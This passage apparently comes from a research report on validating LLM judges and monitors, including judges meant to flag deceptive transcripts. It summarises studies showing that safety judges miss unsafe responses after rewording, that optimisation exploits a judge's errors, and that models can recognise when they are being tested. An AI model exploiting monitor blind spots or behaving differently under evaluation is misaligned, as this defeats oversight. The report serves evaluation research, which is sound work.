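The recorded discussions help explain why the researchers disagreed so much. In 17% of disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, and in another 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix both. In 23% they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Those questions have answers, but nobody knew them yet. In 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success, or combined these differently. For that last group there may be no right answer to find, and the first premise fails. (A language model sorted the disagreements into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.)

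### How the models did

Claude Fable 5, the best model Baig and colleagues tested, agreed with the labels 60% of the time when it did the most reasoning and 48% when it did little. The other models' agreement went as low as about 41%, and nearly all of them were close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing.

Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Fable 5's true score could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the models. That range is probably too narrow, because the same proposals appear in several pairs and the labels come from only ten people.

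Some of the models' errors came from applying a different criterion from the researchers'. Both had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did so anyway. Hiding the question improved the models' scores by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs written for different questions, not far below the researchers' 77%. Improving the prompt may help a judge with this fault more than improving its judgement would. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

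The comparison with people is not quite like for like. The researchers' scores came after they had talked to a colleague, while each model worked alone. The 77% is also a rate of agreement, which is not the same as accuracy. If every pair has one better proposal, and the label and a second researcher are each right with probability a, independently of each other, they will agree with probability

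a² + (1 − a)²

Setting this equal to 0.77 gives a ≈ 0.87. On these assumptions, about 13% of the labels are wrong, and a perfect judge would score about 87%. Fable 5's 60% would correspond to choosing the better proposal about 64% of the time. If the researchers share some mistaken belief about what makes good research, more than 13% of the labels are wrong, and the researchers' agreement with each other would not reveal it.

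Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance on TASTE, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, a score near 50% can be partly bad luck. It can also mean that the model often prefers something the researchers don't, such as a direct answer to the question. Either way, a developer can't assume that a judge will match a particular group of experts just because it does well on other benchmarks.

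### What filtering leaves out

Filtering for agreement makes labels more trustworthy by removing the cases on which people disagree. After discussion, the TASTE researchers made 353 comparisons between proposals for the same question. Only 19 of these, about 5%, were both confident and at least two points apart. Someone choosing between research proposals will mostly face comparisons like the other 95%, because people need little help when one proposal is plainly better.

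A judge validated only on clear cases will look better than it is, so a reference set filtered to clear cases is more useful for rejecting judges than for approving them. If a judge can't tell a proposal scored 5 from one scored 2, it is unlikely to do well on closer calls, unless a new prompt would fix the problem. But a judge that does well on the clear cases may still do no better than chance on the close ones.

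The developer could avoid some of this loss by keeping the disputed items in a separate part of the reference set, collecting response sets for them, reporting the judge's results on them separately, and saying what share of real cases resemble them. A judge that is certain of its answer to an item on which the experts split evenly is probably overconfident, so these items are useful even when nobody can say which answer is right. Chen and colleagues did part of this. They dropped two kinds of edit because their annotators couldn't agree on them, but they published the agreement figures and named the excluded edits, so readers can see that the study doesn't cover them.

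Expert labels also take a lot of time to produce. At the planned pace of two and a half hours for every five questions, TASTE took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly one hour for each pair that passed the filters. To halve the uncertainty on a model's score, a developer would need about four times as many pairs. For arithmetic, a program can produce thousands of known answers in seconds. For judgements about research, ten experts produced enough labels to show that most models were not clearly better than chance, but too few to identify the best model.

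## What counts as passing

After a judge has been run on a reference set, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough. The third premise of the argument for validation is that an acceptance criterion fixed in advance can settle this. According to Norman and colleagues, developers mostly rely on raw agreement with human labels. Raw agreement is a poor criterion because the same judge can score well or badly depending on how the calculation treats ties and how common each label is.

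### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues tested 21 models from nine providers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 verdicts on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, labeled with experts' preferences. JudgeBench has 350 pairs labeled for objective correctness in subjects such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one answer is labeled as better.

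The table gives averages over the 21 judges. The last column shows the kappa that the same raw agreement would produce if there were only two labels and both were equally common.

| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Kappa | Range of kappa | Kappa expected with two balanced labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83% | 0.44 | 0.38 to 0.51 | 0.66 |
| JudgeBench | 79% | 0.55 | 0.27 to 0.88 | 0.58 |
| RewardBench | 91% | 0.81 | 0.62 to 0.90 | 0.82 |

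Correcting for chance explains nearly all of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on JudgeBench and RewardBench, but less than half of it on MT-Bench. With two balanced labels, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, but Norman and colleagues report a kappa of only about 0.48 for a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench.

Most of the rest of the gap between the raw figure and kappa comes from ties, which only kappa includes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, reports that GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of pairs when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. If the three outcomes are about equally common, chance agreement is one third, and 66% gives a kappa of 0.49. So about 19 points of the gap come from ties and about 17 from chance.

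Judges lose so much agreement on ties because they seldom declare one. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons ties. Developers can probably ignore ties if they want to know which of two models people prefer, but not if they use the judge to remove training pairs that have no clear winner.

For a given number of labels, two raters with the same labeling habits agree least often by chance when all the labels are equally common. Norman and colleagues' alternative explanation for the larger gap on MT-Bench, that balanced labels raise chance agreement, is therefore incorrect.

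The judges' ranking also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top four on all three benchmarks. Some of this movement is noise, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench are less than one point of kappa apart and the sampling error is about 1.5 points. But Llama's kappa of 0.28 on JudgeBench is far below the leaders' 0.84 and 0.88, so a model that predicts well which answer people will like may still be bad at identifying the correct proof.

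The study also found that a judge with little overall preference for either position can still change many verdicts when the answers are swapped. Swapping changed 18% of MiniMax M2.7's verdicts, but the changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out, so it favoured one position by only 2 percentage points overall. Some of those changes were probably random, since MiniMax was also the least repeatable judge. Most judges were more sensitive to order on harder questions. GPT-4o mini, for example, changed 13% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 38% on the harder JudgeBench.

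Norman and colleagues turned off or limited built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so those models might do better with full reasoning. They recommend that anyone deploying a judge report kappa, swap the answers' order, rerun the judge at least three times and use at least two benchmarks. If the judge is highly repeatable, its position bias should also be below 10 points. These checks are sensible, but none sets a minimum for how often the judge should be right.

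### When one label is rare

Kappa can also make a good judge look useless. The judge in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Its kappa depends heavily on how common deception is:

| Prevalence of deception | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 94.5% | 0.74 |
| 1% | 95.0% | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 95.0% | 0.03 |

The judge's two error rates are the same in every row, but with a pass mark of 0.6 it would pass at a prevalence of 10% and fail at 1%.

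In the extreme case, every judge's kappa is zero. If an evaluator loads RewardBench without shuffling the answers, the better answer comes first in every pair. The correct verdict is then always "A", so the observed agreement equals the chance agreement. Norman and colleagues had predicted kappas near zero on this benchmark, but when they shuffled the positions, as the benchmark's own software does, the judges' kappas were between 0.62 and 0.90.

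The same thing happens with human raters. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, had two annotators check 200 pairs of answers that were supposed to be equivalent. The annotators agreed on 184 pairs, calling 183 of them equivalent. Cohen's kappa for those figures would be at most 0.10. Zhao and colleagues avoided kappa and reported, among other measures, an adjusted version called PABAK, which for two labels is twice the raw agreement minus one. It came to 0.84.

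PABAK has the same weakness as raw agreement. A judge that called all 10,000 transcripts honest would score 0.98. It is safer to report sensitivity and specificity separately, with the counts used to calculate them, and to set a criterion for each.

### Edits that should and should not change a verdict

A judge may also match the labels by picking up surface clues, so Chen and colleagues propose testing it on edited copies of the same text. A good judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the meaning alone, and change it when an edit alters the meaning in a way that matters. This gives two rates:

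S (invariance) = share of meaning-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same

R (responsiveness) = share of meaning-changing edits after which the verdict changes

Chen and colleagues call R "construct sensitivity", but it is not the sensitivity of the two-by-two table.

A judge that gives every item the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0, and a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Averaging the two rates would give both judges 0.5 even though neither is useful, so a criterion needs a minimum for each rate. Tests that only reformat, reorder or pad the text measure S alone, so a judge that gives every item the same verdict would pass them.

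The experiment used the 246 confirmed exaggerations from the previous section, along with 96 edits that changed only a claim's format, tone or word order. Seven models graded how well each claim stayed within its evidence. Chen and colleagues then chose a cut-off for each model that kept S at 0.90 or higher, because any judge can raise R by reacting to everything.

On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, meaning that the verdict changed after about 5% of the harmless edits and 32% of the exaggerations. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.561, while Llama 4 Scout's was only 0.093. Verdicts changed more often when an edit made a claim cover more cases (0.383) than when it made the claim more confident (0.262). Deleting a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict least often, only 21% of the time.

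The best judges are probably better than these figures suggest. All seven models were small or inexpensive. The exaggerations were also subtle, and a judge could lower a claim's grade slightly without crossing the cut-off. But there were only three kinds of harmless edit, and a wider range might have exposed more instability.

Developers can create this fault in stronger models by trying to remove a bias. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 pairs of answers with the same content, one of them decorated with source labels and citations. With a plain prompt, the model chose the decorated answer 86% of the time on one set of questions. Increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations removed this preference. They then tried the same prompts on 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion but the decorated one left out or weakened a step. Both annotators preferred the complete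 answer in 91 of these pairs.

GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer every time with the plain prompt, but only 2% of the time with the strictest one, when it called nearly all the other pairs ties. The strictest prompt was a stress test, but a milder one that put correctness first still lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate to 71.5%. The judges may have been following their instructions, since both conclusions were correct. But a developer who tested only for citation bias would have concluded that the strictest prompt was the best. A check on obvious errors would not have caught the problem either, because the judges still chose the correct answer at least 93% of the time when the other was wrong.

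### Identical answers

A simpler test is to show the judge the same answer twice. The correct verdict is always a tie, so nobody has to label anything. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) use this test in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, named after the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. The MT-Bench developers had tried it in 2023, and their judges always declared a tie.

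A judge that calls everything a tie would also pass the first test, so Usami and colleagues added a second one using the same 102 questions from RewardBench 2. The judge had to choose between a better and a worse answer, and a tie counted as a failure. They fixed both criteria in advance. The judge had to prefer one of two identical answers less than 5% of the time, and choose the better answer at least 75% of the time. Both the observed rate and its 95% confidence bound had to meet the limit in each test.

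| Judge and prompt | False preferences (upper bound) | Correct choices (lower bound) | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 (2.9%) | 82% (78%) | Both tests |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 (2.9%) | 59% (54%) | Identical answers only |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 (2.9%) | 87% (83%) | Both tests |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 (2.9%) | 79% (74.5%) | Identical answers only |
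| gpt-oss-120b, neutral | 2 of 102 (6.0%) | 89% (85%) | Correct choices only |

Two of these failures were close. Qwen3.6 with the strict prompt missed the limit by half a point. gpt-oss had an observed rate of 2%, well below 5%, but two false preferences in 102 pairs are too many to rule out a true rate of 6%. Neither result shows that the judge is bad, but the limits have to be fixed beforehand because it would be tempting to move one by half a point after a close result.

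A judge can also pass overall but do poorly on one type of question. In a follow-up with 485 questions, another Qwen model passed both tests with both prompts. But with the strict prompt, it agreed with the dataset in only 58 of 154 comparisons (38%) on questions about following precise instructions. A developer who needs the judge for such questions should set a separate criterion for them.

Failures need a separate count for each test and another for the surrounding software. Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical text but picked a winner in all 80 pairs of blank answers. Combining the two gives a failure rate of 67%, which is accurate for neither test. Another model wrapped 211 of its 612 verdicts in formatting that the software could not accept, and Usami and colleagues refused to score it.

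### How many items a test needs

The upper bounds in the table follow from a short calculation. If a judge misses a share p of truly positive items, and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses none of n positive items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the bound 3/n appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 102 items and no errors, the bound is 2.9%. To show that a judge misses fewer than 1% of positive items, a developer needs about 300 positive items and no misses. With one miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the developer needs about 470 positive items. With two misses, the developer needs about 630.

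Even a very good judge can easily fail a test this strict. A judge that truly misses 0.5% of positive items has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 of them without a miss. A developer who expects a judge of that quality should plan for many more items or accept a looser limit.

Only positive cases count towards these totals. At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample would need about 30,000 transcripts to include 300 deceptive ones, so developers usually have to build positive cases or search for them. They shouldn't search with the judge itself, because the cases it misses would never enter the reference set and the judge's sensitivity would look perfect. The same calculation applies to false alarms, so showing that a judge wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of honest transcripts takes about 3,000 honest transcripts with none flagged.

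The calculation also assumes that the items are independent. Usami and colleagues also tested three judges on 96 pairs of programs that were written differently but did the same thing, and the judges correctly declared a tie on every pair. This gives a nominal upper bound of 3.1% on the error rate. But all 96 pairs came from eight templates, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of program than 96 unrelated pairs would have been.

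### Deriving a criterion from the costs of errors

How low the error rates need to be depends on what the errors cost and on what the developer would do without the judge. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the extra cost of missing a positive item rather than catching it, and π the prevalence. The expected cost of the judge's errors per item is

π × (1 − Se) × M + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp) × F

Without the judge, the developer could ignore every item, at a cost of π × M, or have people read every item, at a cost of (1 − π) × F. The judge is worth using only if it is cheaper than both. Rearranging gives the condition

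(1 − Se) / Sp < (1 − π)F / (πM) < Se / (1 − Sp)

For the judge in the running example, at a prevalence of 1%, this holds when a miss is between about 5.5 and 940 times as bad as a false alarm. The table shows the total loss for 10,000 transcripts, counting each false alarm as 1 unit.

| Cost of a miss | Use the judge | Ignore everything | Read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 545 | 500 | 9,900 |
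| 500 | 5,495 | 50,000 | 9,900 |
| 2,000 | 20,495 | 200,000 | 9,900 |

If a miss costs 500 units, the judge is the cheapest option. If it costs 2,000, reading everything is cheaper. (This assumes that people make no mistakes when they read a transcript, and that there are enough people to read 10,000.)

The condition gives an acceptance criterion. If the judge's specificity is 0.95 and a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, its sensitivity must be above 0.81. A judge that catches 90 of 100 deceptive transcripts passes, because the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is about 0.84. If a miss is 2,000 times as bad, the required sensitivity rises to 0.95 and the same judge fails.

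The main objection to the third premise was that developers often don't know how bad an error is. For screening, a rough idea may be enough. A developer who can't quantify the harm from missing a case of deception may still be sure that catching one is worth reading 6 honest transcripts but not 940. A rough idea helps less when the judge is close to one of the limits, or in training, where the harm from a wrong verdict depends on what the model learns from it. If the goal is only to estimate a rate, developers may not need a pass mark, because they can correct for known error rates.

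The harm done by ties matters too. In the experiment by Usami and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between a better and a worse answer 204 times with each prompt. With the neutral prompt, it made 35 wrong choices and declared 1 tie. With the strict prompt, it made 16 wrong choices, declared 67 ties and gave one unusable response. If the unusable response counts as a wrong choice, the strict prompt is better whenever a tie is less than about 27% as bad as a wrong choice. That could easily be true for someone who can discard tied pairs. The fixed limit of 75% correct choices rejects the strict prompt because it counts ties as wrong choices.

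### Comparing a judge with human annotators

Most common criteria ignore the consequences of errors. On one popular scale, a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and one from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". The judge in the running example is "substantial" at a prevalence of 10% but only "fair" at 1%. Human experts can also fall short of "substantial" agreement. On MT-Bench, they agreed with one another 63% of the time when ties counted, for a kappa of roughly 0.45.

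Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that no universal threshold exists for accuracy or F1. They ask instead whether the judge could replace one of the human annotators. Their test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares that person and the judge with the remaining annotators. The judge beats the person if

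ρ(judge) > ρ(person) − ε

by a statistically significant margin. Here ρ(judge) is the share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the person does, and ρ(person) is the reverse. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

The allowance ε accounts for a judge being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The choice of ε largely determines whether a judge passes. When they varied it for four models on ten datasets, nearly every model passed above 0.3 and nearly every model failed below 0.05. They accept any value the researcher can justify, and the justification may include the consequences of mistakes. But with a single allowance, the researcher can't weight misses and false alarms differently.

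On MT-Bench, none of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tested passed with a basic prompt, although GPT-4 had agreed with experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another in the 2023 study. This may be partly because each annotator had labelled only about 82 items. A bad judge can also pass. On one measure of summary quality, the human annotators gave the top score 89% of the time. The Mistral model passed because it gave the top score about as often, even though its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the annotators'. Calderon and colleagues offer a correction for such lopsided labels.

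Their test requires the same people to label all the items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It measures the agreement among three human ratings of each item, replaces one rating with the judge's, and measures agreement again. Agreement is on a scale like kappa's, and the judge passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%. If the humans' agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall as low as 0.56. About 100 items are often enough.

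Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. One image dataset had independent correct answers, so it could be used to check the test itself. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical human annotator, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

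The permitted loss grows as the humans disagree more, so the test becomes too lenient when they hardly agree. If their agreement is 0.05, the judge can push it below zero and still pass. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. When the TASTE researchers independently compared research proposals, they agreed 53% of the time, or about 0.06 on this scale, so a judge that answered at random might pass against their labels.

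## Whether a pass holds for new cases

A judge meets its acceptance criterion on one reference set, with one model version and one prompt. The fourth premise of the argument for validation is that the judge will do about as well on later cases. Medical researchers don't assume this even for laboratory tests. Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016) write in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* that diagnostic accuracy "is not a fixed property of a test". It typically varies between clinics and patient groups, and with the tests that patients have already had.

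### Spectrum bias in medicine

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why many tests had proved worthless after promising early results. One reason was that researchers had tried them on too narrow a range of people. Patients with advanced disease are easy to tell apart from healthy volunteers, but doctors need tests for harder cases, such as people with early disease or with another illness that causes the same symptoms. A study that leaves these people out makes the test look better than it is, a problem now called spectrum bias.

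Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain how this effect arises. Many diseases are a matter of degree. Doctors diagnose diabetes when blood glucose is above a cut-off, and a small measurement error changes the diagnosis only for people near that cut-off. A test therefore makes more mistakes when more people are near the cut-off. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. The test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% in the population with many people near the cut-off, compared with 98% and 99% in the one where the sick and the healthy formed well-separated groups.

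Adjusting for prevalence therefore corrects only part of the problem, because sensitivity and specificity change too. In a hypothetical example from the same article, a doctor reads a study in which a test for bacterial infection had a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. The study compared infected hospital patients with patients from an orthopaedic clinic. If 10% of the doctor's own patients with coughs and colds have a bacterial infection, 78% of positive results would be right at those rates. A second study, in the general population, finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, at which only 50% of the doctor's positive results would be right.

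Lijmer and colleagues (1999) estimated the average size of the effect from 184 real studies. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* reports, studies that recruited patients and controls separately overstated performance about threefold. The measure was the diagnostic odds ratio:

diagnostic odds ratio = (Se × Sp) / ((1 − Se) × (1 − Sp))

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 has a diagnostic odds ratio of 171. If that figure is three times too high, the true ratio is 57. The judge might then have a sensitivity of 0.75 and the same specificity, or the same sensitivity and a specificity of about 0.86. With the lower specificity and a prevalence of 1%, about 6% of its flags would be right instead of 15%.

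The threefold figure is an average, so it isn't suitable for correcting a particular result. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a review of a molecular test, leaving out the studies with separate control groups made no material difference. But only five studies remained, and the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 0.59 to 0.92, so the review could have missed a moderate effect.

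AI developers can easily build the same flaw into a reference set. If half of its transcripts come from a model instructed to lie and half from a model answering simple questions honestly, the set contains the equivalents of very sick patients and healthy volunteers. It may have no transcripts in which a model slightly distorts the truth or makes an honest mistake that looks like a lie.

### When the cases differ

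Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested five LLM judges on questions from community health workers in Rwanda. The judges and six clinicians rated about 3,000 answers from 1 to 5 on each of 11 criteria. Some answers were by language models and some by other clinicians. A judge counted as matching the six clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

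Claude 4.1 Opus did best of the individual judges, with 4 matches out of 11. A weighted combination of three judges had 5 matches. GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians on 8 criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient on 8. On the criterion about demographic bias, the judges gave nearly every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians disagreed among themselves about which answers were biased.

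By contrast, Williams and colleagues note that OpenAI reported that its grader matched physicians on all 34 criteria it examined in HealthBench. A developer who relied on that result in Rwanda would have been badly wrong, but the change of country may not be the main reason. HealthBench's grader applies yes-or-no criteria written for each conversation, such as whether a reply states the right dose. The Rwandan study used general criteria and a five-point scale, which leave more room for interpretation. It also used different judge models and a simple prompt without local clinical guidelines.

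A comparison within the Rwandan study better isolates the effect of changing the cases. With the same judges, switching from English to Kinyarwanda widened the gap between MedGemma's scores and the clinicians' by 0.24 points, more than the whole tolerance. The switch widened GPT-5's gap by 0.12 and Claude's by 0.05, but narrowed GPT-OSS's by 0.13. A developer could not have predicted these changes from the English results.

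The clinicians were an imperfect standard. Their odds of giving a higher rating were 2.65 times as high when a human had written the answer, so a judge without that preference would have had trouble matching their ratings. Random disagreement among the clinicians probably matters less, because the study compared average scores.

Even a change of style can make a judge miss unsafe responses. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 model responses, half of them unsafe, in three styles. People who labelled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. Four safety judges, models that classify responses as safe or unsafe, then judged the original and rewritten responses. The table gives the results for the style that caused the most misses.

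| Safety judge | Unsafe responses missed before rewriting (of 50) | Missed after rewriting (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 35 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 2 | 1 |

If the minimum sensitivity were set at 0.80, the HarmBench judge would pass on the original responses (0.88) and fail on the rewritten ones (0.64). The other styles did less harm, and rewriting the responses as bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy. The size of each change is uncertain, particularly for WildGuard, because there were only 50 unsafe responses. But style affected the four judges so differently that a developer would have to test each one separately.

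*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four safety judges performed close to chance on human-labelled outputs unlike those in their validation sets. However, the test included only outputs that another judge had already flagged, which excluded most of the easy safe ones.

The definition of a positive case can also change. A company might use a safety judge for a children's product, then rewrite the definition of "unsafe" in the prompt and use the same judge for a medical product. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they can learn from new information but seldom change their verdicts when the context or the safety definition conflicts with their existing tendencies. The medical product's team would need labels that follow its own definition to check whether the judge still applies the old one.

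The cases a judge must assess also change over time. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, point out that researchers often validate judges on outputs from systems that were the best when the test collection was built. Such a study can show that a judge recognises the best systems of that period, but developers mostly want to know about systems that don't exist yet.

### When the judge changes

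Developers frequently edit judge prompts, often without thinking of the result as a new judge. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts that gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same definition of harm in different words. Claude used each prompt to judge six models' responses to 400 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

The measured share of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the judge's prompt. Some prompts used different methods, such as telling the judge to assess each claim separately, but most of the variation came from wording alone. Results differed by up to 20.1 percentage points between prompts with the same method. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of four prompt designs, and the third wording gave the highest average rate in all four. Two of these third wordings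 described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist", but the other two gave it no persona and produced similar rates, so the persona can't be the main reason.

Rewording the prompt had a very uneven effect across models and types of request. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points. The rate for copyright requests moved by 39.6 points, while no other type moved by more than 5.4. Averaged over the six models, the harmful share ranged from about 6% to 18% depending on the prompt. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the benchmark, so they could account for about 10 of those 12 points. A developer who only cares about cybercrime may therefore see a smaller effect from rewording than the headline figure. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model with every prompt, though models in the middle of the ranking changed places.

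Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which wording was right. It does show that a pass for one wording is weak evidence about another on contested material. When Yorke reran an unchanged judge, the overall score moved by only about a point, so chance is unlikely to explain differences of 20 points.

Replacing the model behind the prompt can matter as much. In Rwanda, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given the same criteria but erred in opposite directions. Successive versions of one model probably differ less than models from competing companies, but few users check for differences between versions, and none did in the healthcare studies Li and colleagues reviewed. Zhang also tried other judge models. GLM-5 gave higher rates of harm than Claude, but Zhang tested it only with the prompt wordings that had made Claude strictest, so the model may not explain the difference.

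A developer who has kept the reference set can retest the judge on it after an update with little extra work, because people have already labelled the items. The old and new results should be compared item by item. Suppose both versions are right on 450 of 500 items. The new version may have corrected 30 old errors and made 30 new ones. If all the new errors are missed cases of sabotage, the unchanged accuracy of 90% does not show that the new version is as safe to use as the old one.

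### When developers optimise a system against the judge

Developers often use a judge's verdicts to improve the system that the judge will later assess. They may train a model on the verdicts, or produce many versions and keep the one with the highest score. Either way, the outputs shift toward what the judge rewards, so developers can no longer assume that the judge's errors on earlier outputs are a guide to its errors on the new ones.

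Selection alone is enough to cause this. Suppose a judge's score for each version is the version's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with variances σ_q² and σ_e². The expected true advantage of the winner over the average version is

true advantage = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²) × advantage in the judge's score

If quality and the judge's error vary equally, half of the winner's apparent advantage is error. With 100 versions, and a standard deviation of 1 point for both quality and error, the winner will score about 3.5 points above average but be only about 1.8 points better. This gap may grow in training, because the model can keep moving towards whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

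Dietz and colleagues found a similar pattern in search systems. They took systems from a 2024 competition and used an LLM judge called Umbrela to reorder the documents each system had found. Human assessors confirmed that this improved the results. They then used Umbrela to score the reordered results. Umbrela's scores and the human assessors' scores differed on which of two systems was better for 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems. On a measure where 1 is perfect, twelve systems scored above 0.95 with Umbrela but 0.68 to 0.72 with the human assessors.

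This was an extreme case, because the same judge both ordered the documents and scored the order. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, an undated post by Dietz, goes further, saying that a judge is ineffective if its prompt closely mirrors the one that generated the output. That seems too strong as a general rule, since reordering with Umbrela did help. But the post is right that the failure is silent, because the scores rise as they would if everything were working.

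In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report on systems that rewrite their own prompts, Wahi (2026) argues that optimisation selects for a judge's errors instead of averaging them out. In one case, an automatic change left a judge unable to grade anything, yet its measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points on a five-point scale, so the software kept the change. Wahi is the only author and most of the test suites were small, so the report shows that such failures happen but not how often.

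Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one model for evaluation and keeping it out of every system under test. This removes the most direct connection between judge and system, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may share preferences. Having people label a sample of the optimised system's outputs is a stronger check. The sample should include outputs that the judge scored highly, because optimisation is most likely to have concentrated the judge's errors there.

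### When the judge has seen the reference set

A judge that saw the reference set in training may remember some of the answers. If it remembers the labels for a share c of the items and has a true accuracy of a on the rest, its measured accuracy will be

measured accuracy = c + (1 − c) × a

A judge with a true accuracy of 80% will score 86% on the reference set if it has memorized 30% of the labels. Its verdicts will not show which items it memorized.

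The responses and labels in the *Know Thy Judge* dataset were already public when three of the four judges came out, and Eiras and colleagues say those judges may have been trained on them or on very similar data. WildGuard and LLaMA Guard 3, the two best judges, were among the three. Their accuracy on the rewritten responses stayed within three points of the original 93% and 92%, so memorizing the exact text can't explain much of their success, but they could still have learned from similar examples.

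Revising the prompt to remove the judge's errors on the reference set can inflate its score there, even without any training, so prompt writers should keep some items back for a single final test. If the model learns from public data, the developer should also write or collect some items after the model's release and never publish them. A much lower score on these new items than on equally difficult old ones would suggest that the old result was inflated.

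### Declared and blind tests

A judge might also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Forensic laboratories have the same worry about examiners, who may take more care in a declared proficiency test because they know it is a test. In a blind test, the laboratory slips an invented case into their normal work.

The Houston Forensic Science Center has given its firearms examiners blind tests. The examiners were no less likely to call comparisons of items fired from different guns inconclusive than the volunteers in an FBI study, who knew they were being tested. But the guns, ammunition and laboratories also differed, so comparing the two results can't isolate the effect of knowing about the test. Measuring that effect would require giving the same items to similar examiners in both blind and declared tests.

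Many language models can recognise tests from their content. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models read transcripts and estimate whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. They scored above 0.75 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. This doesn't show that the models act on their ability to recognise tests. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that in earlier work by Needham and colleagues, even the best model was worse at recognising tests than a simple human baseline.

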